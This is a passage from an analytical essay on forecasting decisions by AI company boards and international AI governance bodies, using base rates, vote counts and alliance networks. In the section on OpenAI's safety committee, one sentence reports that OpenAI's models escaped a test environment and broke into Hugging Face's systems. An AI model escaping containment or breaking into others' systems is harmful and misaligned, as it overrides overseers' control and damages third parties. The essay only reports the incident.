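The timing of a forecast also mattered a great deal that weekend. Late on the Sunday, talks about Altman's return had failed, the board had appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft was about to announce that it was hiring Altman. Someone forecasting from the news at that point would probably have given him a small chance of returning, but two days later he had a deal to come back. A price or probability from those days is of little use without the hour it was recorded, as is also true of papal prices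 from between the white smoke and the announcement.

The settlement changed the board's membership, which any later forecast would have to take into account. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor became chair. NTD's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI's Board of Directors Amid Reshuffle* reports that Altman later rejoined along with three new directors. Of the 11 people now on the Foundation's board, only Altman and D'Angelo were directors before the dismissal. Khanna and Ma's research on Chinese boards suggests that directors who join under a powerful leader oppose that leader less often, but D'Angelo has voted to remove Altman before, despite a tie to him.

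Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and D'Angelo both own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The shared Cerebras stake gives Altman and D'Angelo a reason to want the contract to succeed, but a forecaster can't tell from it whether D'Angelo would defend Altman in a dispute over something else.

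### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his private life that raised national security concerns. Nvidia's chair then said the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). Days later, on November 23, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

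President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the decision followed an assessment involving senior US officials. The board said the government's input had left it confident that Huang was not a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). A governance expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* saw a "lack of courage" in the reversal.

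Ties between Nvidia's directors can't explain a unanimous vote, because there was no division to predict. It was more useful to ask what could change the whole board's mind at once. Huang owns only a few percent of the company, so he couldn't force his way back as Zuckerberg could at Meta. But the government had raised the security concern that stood in his way, or was at least the only body that could credibly dismiss it, and it also controls which chips Nvidia may export.

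Trump's post was probably more like a late leak than a forecast. Officials must have begun their assessment before he wrote it, so he may have known that the board was ready to act. A forecaster who saw the post that Sunday should have sharply raised the probability of a return, whether Trump was reporting the decision or causing it.

The OpenAI and Nvidia cases can't show how often AI companies take their chief executives back, since both are famous partly because the chief executive returned. To estimate a base rate, a researcher would have to list all the forced departures at comparable companies, including the many that attracted little attention, and count the returns.

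### Which decisions depend on ties

A board's decisions differ in how much its members' relationships matter.

| Decision | What probably drives it | Early evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a chief executive | Ties and private judgments for the vote; outside leverage for whether it lasts | Directors leaving, signs of a crisis |
| Appointing a director | Law for the deadline; ties for the name | Legal agreements, business partners |
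| Listing shares | Incentives | Regulatory filings, new directors from finance |
| Delaying a model | Law for who has the power; test results and competition for its use | Safety incidents, release dates |
| Accepting outside audit | Law, government pressure and rivals' choices | Draft laws, joint commitments |

Christiano's appointment was partly predictable from a legal document. OpenAI had agreed with California to have, by late October 2026, a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) still criticized OpenAI for not having named one. Christiano joined that month. Someone who had read the agreement could have given a high probability to an appointment before the deadline without knowing any of the directors, but predicting that it would be Christiano would have been much harder.

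Ties may be more useful for forecasting the other appointments. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, as Not For Private Gain points out. A list of major customers' chief executives might have included them, but it would have been long.

Companies signal a share listing well in advance. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted draft documents to the regulator and that the sale would depend on market conditions. It filed publicly on October 26 and started trading on November 19, 171 days after the first announcement. By October the main uncertainty was the state of the stock market, which directors' friendships do not help to forecast. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI may list in 2027. Adding two finance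 executives to the board fits that plan, although companies appoint such people for other reasons too.

Of the decisions covered here, only model delays at OpenAI have something like a base rate. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and under the agreement with California its members may consider only OpenAI's mission in such decisions, not investors' profits. Kolter testified in the trial over Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review.

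The document that sets out the committee's powers dates from September 2024. By the trial in spring 2026, about 20 months later, the committee had made two formal requests. If requests arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next six months is 45%. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval corresponds to chances from 7% to 89%.

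Outsiders also have no reliable way to check such a forecast. The two requests became public because a lawyer asked a witness about them under oath, and Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside knows when or why the committee made them. It is also not known what part the committee played before OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026. A forecaster could instead predict whether a named model will be released by a certain date, which anyone can check. But the result would not show what the committee decided, since engineering problems, weak test results and marketing plans also cause delays. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing when its model Astra approached a critical level of hacking ability, but there is no public sign that the committee ordered the pause.

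Decisions about outside audits depend least on directors' personal relationships. An audit takes up a company's time and exposes its secrets, which is easier to accept if competitors are audited too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to host outside evaluators but to take further steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. After the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI asked California's governor to add independent audits to the state's AI safety law. Forecasting these decisions is more like forecasting those of a standards committee than a vote of directors, because the relationships that matter are between companies and governments.

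### How to forecast a board decision

A forecaster should start by writing a question that anyone could later settle from public sources. Small differences in wording can reverse the answer. "Will OpenAI's board dismiss Altman in 2023?" and "Will Altman be chief executive on December 31, 2023?" both resolved yes. A forecaster who gave the first question 1% and the second 99%, based on the same beliefs, would have done terribly on the first and very well on the second.

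The forecaster should next find out who can make the decision and how many votes they need, as with the two routes to dismissing Altman. This means checking for vacant seats, rules for breaking tied votes and anyone who can overturn the result. The forecaster should also decide at this stage which relationships to count, how to measure them and how much weight to give the measure. For a dismissal, each director's relationship with the chief executive seems a better choice than centrality in the whole board, given the research on friends and patrons. But Sutskever had one of the strongest such relationships and still voted to dismiss Altman, so a modest weight is safer.

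Then comes the base rate. Suppose that in an average year 3% of chief executives lose their jobs by force and 7% leave for other reasons. The forecaster believes that the board's ties double the risk of dismissal, to 6%, and that one dismissal in five ends with the chief executive's return within the year. The chance that a different person will be in charge at the end of the year is then 6% × 0.8 + 7%, or about 12%. Without the adjustment for ties it would be 3% × 0.8 + 7%, or about 9%. (The sum ignores the small chance of both kinds of departure in one year.)

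The one-in-five figure for a return is a guess, and it is where outsiders with leverage belong. A forecaster should list them by name and note what each could do:

- **Staff** can leave together, and at Anthropic employees also have a formal vote on some matters.
- **Investors and suppliers** can withhold money or computing power. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, according to Zinner, and none of those shares carries a general vote. But suppliers' contracts control when Anthropic can draw some of its financing. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to put pressure on the company.
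- **Governments** can approve or forbid exports, open investigations or, as at Nvidia, vouch for someone.

For each group that might oppose a board's decision, the forecaster should estimate the chance that the group would try to reverse it and the chance that the group would succeed. At OpenAI in 2023, both chances were high because almost the whole staff had another job offer. Both might be much lower at a company whose employees were divided.

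Finally, the forecaster should publish dated probabilities, along with a second set that ignores the members' ties. Both sets are needed to tell whether the ties improved the forecast. If a prediction market covers the same question, the forecaster should include its price, though markets on these companies have mostly been about financial questions. Mowshowitz, for example, used prediction markets to estimate that Anthropic's value fell about 4% on news of slower growth.

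There are too few AI companies to test the method on dismissals using them alone. In the earlier example of 2,000 companies, knowing which chief executives had friends on the board improved the average log score by 0.0013. It would take about 6,000 company-years of data for an advantage that small to reach two standard errors above zero. That is about 1,200 years for five AI companies, but three years for 2,000 listed companies. It therefore makes sense to test the method on ordinary companies and then apply it to AI companies, although few ordinary companies have a nonprofit or a trust choosing their directors.

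Questions about appointments, committee seats, filings and release dates come up more often. Five companies with ten such questions each per year would produce 250 results in five years. That would be enough to identify a forecaster with a large advantage, but probably not to measure how much knowledge of the members' relationships contributed to it.

### Are these forecasts worth making?

The best argument for these forecasts is that preparing them is useful even if the probabilities are poor. Christiano's appointment made it easier for the Foundation to overrule the company, although critics described it as the bare minimum that the agreement required, and by headcount it was. Before he joined, the Foundation had ten directors, so a majority of six without Altman needed Kolter and five of the eight other overlapping directors. That was no easier than winning a vote on the company's board.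 With Christiano and Kolter, four of the eight are enough. Regulators can work out these vote counts from the documents in an afternoon.

A customer that depends on one company's models, or an official who relies on a safety commitment made by its chief executive, also has to plan for a sudden change of leadership, and even a rough warning would help. A 6% yearly chance of dismissal comes to about 27% over five years.

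The argument against forecasting these boards' decisions is that a forecast for a single year rarely changes what anyone should do. A customer that needs a backup supplier when the chance of a new chief executive is 12% also needs one when it is 9%. The probabilities would change much more in a crisis, but they would then depend mainly on private information and outsiders' reactions.

Publishing a forecast could also affect the decision. The four OpenAI directors relied on surprise and kept their plan from Brockman and Microsoft. If a respected forecaster had announced in October 2023 that Sutskever held the deciding vote, Altman could have tried to win him back or to add a friendly director to the board. Such a forecast would help a chief executive avoid the board's oversight. A prediction market on Altman's dismissal would also have let any of the four bet on it before voting for it.

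Forecasters could reduce the first risk by publishing a probability for the whole board and keeping their estimates for individual directors sealed until after the decision. The forecasts could still be scored, but outsiders would be less likely to spot an error about a director's ties in time for the forecaster to correct it.

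## Forecasting decisions by international AI bodies

Governments and outside experts, rather than directors, make the decisions of international AI bodies. Some members vote as a government or national organization instructs them, and others sit as individuals. For members under instructions, ties between states or companies matter far more than the delegates' own friendships. For individuals, a forecaster would look at the papers, employers and earlier panels they share with other members.

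### Who sits on the bodies

| Body | Members | How they get their seats | How the body decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 individuals | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Writes an annual report and elects its own co-chairs |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and other groups taking part | Automatic for states | Discusses, without voting on rules |
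| EU AI Board | 27, one for each EU country | Each government names its own | Mostly gives advice; needs two thirds to set its own procedure |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 individuals | The European Commission selects them | Advises the Commission and can alert it to dangerous models |
| Network of national AI institutes | Institutes of nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Governments join | By agreement among the institutes |
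| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which writes world standards for AI | National standards organizations | Each country's organization chooses to join | On a full draft, two thirds of participating members must approve and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which writes European standards for AI | National standards organizations | Membership of the two European standards bodies | By consensus while drafting; final votes also take population into account |

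The network of institutes began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

The two UN bodies are the newest. The General Assembly set their rules on August 26, 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

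### Experts who sit as individuals

Of these bodies, the Panel most resembles a conclave, because its members are a few dozen named people who are not supposed to take instructions. At their first meeting, on March 3, 2026, they elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The UN's *Panel Members* describes Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

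A co-authorship network would probably have ranked Bengio near the top and Ressa near the bottom, because even well-known journalists rarely write scientific papers. A forecaster who also knew that one co-chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one could have treated the choice as two elections with 20 candidates each. A random guess would then have had a 1 in 400 chance of naming both winners. The co-authorship network would have improved the odds for Bengio's seat and worsened them for Ressa's. A network based on prizes or public appointments might have identified her, but that is easy to suggest after the election.

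A forecaster could build a better network from published data. The Panel's members have published biographies, databases list their co-authors, and experts on the EU's panel must publish declarations of their interests. The Panel's 40 members make 780 possible pairs, few enough to check by hand. However, the forecaster would have no record of votes to test the network on.

The members' independence is also uncertain. They include nationals of Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels depend on a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that reflect political realities, and scientists,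 who need freedom from political influence. If governments start pressuring their nationals, ties between states will predict the Panel's disagreements better than members' shared papers do. If anyone leaks or publishes dissents, forecasters can test which network fits them better.

States will also decide whether the Panel continues. Members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may consider the Panel's future at the session that opens in September 2027, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

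### Grouping states by their alliances

The General Assembly has 193 members and has recorded their votes for decades, so researchers know much more about how states vote than about how experts on panels do. *Network Ties, Social Capital, and Multilateral Cooperation* (Davis and Liu, 2026) tests whether states with many ties to one another also vote together.

Davis and Liu built one network from defense pacts and another from shared membership of international organizations, for 200 countries from 1961 to 2014. The second network linked two states if they shared more organizations than the median pair did that year. They used a third network, of trade agreements, for comparison. They then fitted a relative of the stochastic block model, the method that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo applied to Supreme Court votes. In Davis and Liu's version, a state can belong partly to several groups, and its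 membership can change from year to year.

The defense network has three groups.

| Group | Share of membership | Chance that two members have a pact | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 98.5% | US, UK, Chile, Argentina |
| 2 | 19.1% | 94.5% | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Algeria |
| 3 | 52.3% | 9.2% | China, India, Switzerland, Ukraine |

The chance of a pact between a member of Group 1 and a member of Group 2 is only 0.4%. All these figures are estimates after allowing for trade, distance and similar facts about each pair. Britain and Argentina fall into the same group because they have allies in common, though they have no pact with each other and fought a war in 1982.

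Davis and Liu prefer this model to centrality, which measures how connected a state is but not to whom. They also prefer it to algorithms that find tightly knit camps, because these algorithms can put an isolated state and a well-connected one in the same camp.

They then checked, for 2,643 controversial votes, whether each state voted the same way as most of the other states in its group, using group membership from the year before. States in the two dense groups voted together more often than the isolated states did, even on issues unrelated to defense. The result was similar for shared organizations but not for trade agreements.

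This is useful evidence that ties between states carry information. Turning it into a forecast takes another step. Suppose a state is 60% in Group 1, 10% in Group 2 and 30% in Group 3, and the forecaster expects 10%, 80% and 60% of the groups to approve a resolution. The state's chance of approving is then

0.6 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%

The three approval rates have to come from another source, such as an earlier vote on a similar text. As with the justices, the model predicts who will vote together much better than it predicts how they will vote.

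Davis and Liu's data also end in 2014, long before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The paper counts a "no" vote, an abstention and an absence as the same. That is reasonable for measuring unity, but the difference matters for forecasting whether a UN resolution passes, because it needs more votes for than against and abstentions don't count. Davis and Liu control for many observable similarities between states, but states may form alliances because of shared views that no dataset records.

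### How states have voted on AI

UN members have split over AI in three different ways.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft on military AI, in committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 (North Korea, Russia) | 6, including Belarus and Ethiopia |
| Appointing the Scientific Panel, February 2026 | A large majority | 2 (Paraguay, US) | – |
| Russia's draft on AI governance, in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

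The first result comes from the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the second from the Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

In each of the first two votes, a great power was almost alone in voting no. Russia's partners in Group 2 did not join it in voting against the military AI draft, and America's closest allies did not join the United States in voting against the Panel. A forecaster who assumed that alliance groups vote together would have been wrong about both. Davis and Liu would exclude both votes from their test because neither was close, but a forecaster would have to know that before the vote.

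An American "no" is a poor guide to how US allies will vote. In August 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which passed by 114 to 1, according to the UN. That same month, the General Assembly approved the rules for its AI panel without a vote. Six months later, the United States insisted on a recorded vote to appoint the members, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. A network built from past votes can't show who was unhappy with a decision made without a vote.

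The third vote is the best test of whether past blocs hold. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Russia's draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI. The United States objected that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland voted against as well. Mexico voted in favor, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries were not guaranteed funding to attend the next Global Dialogue. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

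(Kommersant gives 42 abstentions instead of 47. The higher number is more plausible, because it brings the total to 183, the same as in another vote that EconoTimes reports from the same meeting.)

A resolution against being the first to put weapons in space, a cause Russia has promoted for years, provides a comparison. In the 2025 session, the UN recorded 123 votes for it, 52 against and 5 abstentions. If every state had voted the same way on Russia's AI draft, the draft would have passed by 71 votes, but it passed by 22. It had about as many opponents as the space resolution, but 44 fewer supporters and 42 more abstentions.

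A forecaster who copied each state's vote from the space resolution would have predicted the result correctly but got many states wrong. Given the vote totals, at most 79 states can have voted yes both times, at most 52 can have voted no both times, and at most four can have abstained both times, since Switzerland abstained on space and voted against the AI draft. The forecaster would therefore have got at most 135 of 183 states right, or 74%. The true figure is probably lower, because some states will have switched in opposite directions, which the totals don't show. Guessing "yes" for every state would have been right 43% of the time.

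The Western bloc's votes were predictable, although Davis and Liu's alliance network would have missed Switzerland, which belongs to their isolated group and voted with the West. The unpredictable abstentions came from the many developing countries that usually support Russia's texts, or at least don't resist them. Zambia's reason was travel funding, a concern it may share with states that are not its allies, so a list of countries that depend on donors to attend UN meetings might have been more useful than a list of defense pacts.

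### A forecast for the December vote

The full General Assembly must still approve Russia's draft, and Kommersant expected it to consider the draft in December 2026. A forecaster could ask, "Will the General Assembly adopt the AI governance draft that its Second Committee approved in November 2026, by December 31, 2026?" Anyone can check the answer in the UN's press releases.

The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions* lists 39 resolutions that the Assembly adopted in December 2024 on the Second Committee's recommendation, eight of them by recorded vote. The eight contested resolutions are the better comparison. Adding one success and one failure to their record, as the block model does, gives a base rate of 9 out of 10, or 90%. This count leaves out any resolutions that failed, but failures at this stage are rare because every UN member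 also sits on the committee, so the same states vote twice within a few weeks.

**The committee vote.** Attendance usually falls in late December. Two votes on international tax cooperation show by how much.

| Text | Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cooperation, 2023 | 125–48 | 111–46 |
| Tax cooperation, 2024 | 125–9 | 119–9 |
| Russia's AI draft, 2026 | 79–57 | Forecast: between 70–55 and 75–57 |

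The UN's *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation* covers the first committee vote, and the tax news site Regfollower covers the second. The AI forecast applies the same proportional losses to each side, and the draft would still win by 15 to 18 votes.

The draft would fail if 22 of the 47 abstainers switched to "no". If each decided separately and had a 10% chance of switching, about five would switch, and the chance of 22 doing so would be practically zero. But states don't decide separately, and if a group of 25 abstainers agreed to oppose the draft, it would lose by 82 to 79. Relationships between states hardly change the expected result, but they make a large shift possible, in the same way that judges who always vote together make a unanimous court more likely. Nothing suggests that such a group is about to move, so 2% seems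 enough for this risk.

Opponents could also try to block the draft on procedure. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, and the draft won only 58% of the committee vote. But opponents would first need a majority to declare this an important question. If all 79 supporters voted against that, opponents would need the votes of at least 23 abstainers. This route adds another 1% to the estimated chance that the draft fails.

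The General Assembly's December meetings can run late. In 2025 a procedural dispute made it postpone many Third Committee drafts, as the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* describes, though it still dealt with Second Committee texts. It is reasonable to assign a 5% chance that the draft slips past December 31 and another 2% chance that Russia withdraws it or agrees to replace it.

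The forecast is therefore 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 90%. Its log score will be 0.11 if the Assembly adopts the draft in time and 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who ignored the ties would leave out the 2% chance of a coordinated switch and publish 92%. The difference is too small to tell from one vote which forecast was better.

The network is more useful for a harder question, such as how each of the 193 states will vote. The best evidence for that is the list of how each state voted in November. The UN publishes such lists, and the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) also includes voting intentions, which should help with states that missed the vote. A forecaster should predict that nearly every state will repeat its vote, and use the ties only for states likely to switch. The fair test of a network would be to forecast the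 vote on next year's AI draft before the committee holds it.

### National ballots on AI standards

Each country has one vote in SC 42, and its national standards organization decides how to cast it. Companies that want to influence the vote do so earlier, in the national committee that prepares the country's position. For the United States, that work takes place within INCITS. The study of INCITS ballots on computer interfaces found that firms central in commercial alliances were more likely to hold out, so ties between companies may help predict the American position. Forecasting the whole ballot would require similar data for every country, and a multinational may have people on several national committees at once.

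The limit on votes against a draft is stricter than the requirement for a two-thirds majority. Abstentions don't count. If 36 participating members vote and nobody else does, a two-thirds majority would allow 12 votes against, but the limit of a quarter allows only 9. Ten countries can therefore stop a draft that 26 support. A forecaster should pay less attention to the average country's opinion of the draft than to whether a group of ten might act together, such as countries whose industries already use a competing approach.

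The ISO website lists the countries that participate in SC 42 and those that only observe, and it shows which stage each draft has reached. It does not publish each country's vote or the comments submitted with it, which go to the members. JTC 21 works in a similar way. People on the committees could build a good model from the ballots they receive, but outsiders can forecast only whether and when a draft moves to the next stage.

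Little research covers who takes part in AI standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the roughly 140 people it identified in JTC 21 worked for companies or consultancies. If Simcoe's results for internet standards carry over, a large commercial presence would predict delay. JTC 21's standards have run late, but the committee also has an unusually hard job because its standards have to spell out what the EU's AI Act requires.

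The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat, which nominates the committee's chair, and the parent committee approves the nomination. To predict the chair, a forecaster should ask whom ANSI would pick and doesn't need a network of the members.

### Where one state can block

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, show that a membership network may matter little under a consensus rule. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block an agreement. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules in November 2026. Activists noted that most countries supported work toward a treaty, and they accused Russia and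 the United States of blocking stronger language. The countries at the talks agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

Suppose 126 countries were certain to accept binding rules, and only Russia and the United States were in doubt. The chance of agreement would depend on those two governments and on whether they act together, as with the vetoes in the race for UN Secretary-General. Even perfect knowledge of the ties among the other 126 would not change the forecast. A forecaster would do better to study the two governments' weapons programs and what each might want in exchange.

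Small differences in the question can change the answer here too. "Will the talks end in an agreement?" resolved yes, but "Will they commit to binding rules?" resolved no. Under a consensus rule, members often settle for a text weak enough for everyone to accept, so asking whether they will reach an agreement will usually get a yes and provide little information.

The Global Dialogue and the network of AI institutes leave even less to predict because they hold no contested votes. Whether the institutes agree on a joint testing method probably depends on the few governments with the largest AI companies and the most technical staff.

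Ties between states could become useful for forecasting again if supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated it in another forum. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how much support a text can get where no state has a veto. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban landmines went outside the same convention and negotiated a separate treaty, which the United States and Russia never joined. If countries did the same for autonomous weapons, each would have to decide whether to sign, and its allies' choices would be some of the best evidence of what it would do.
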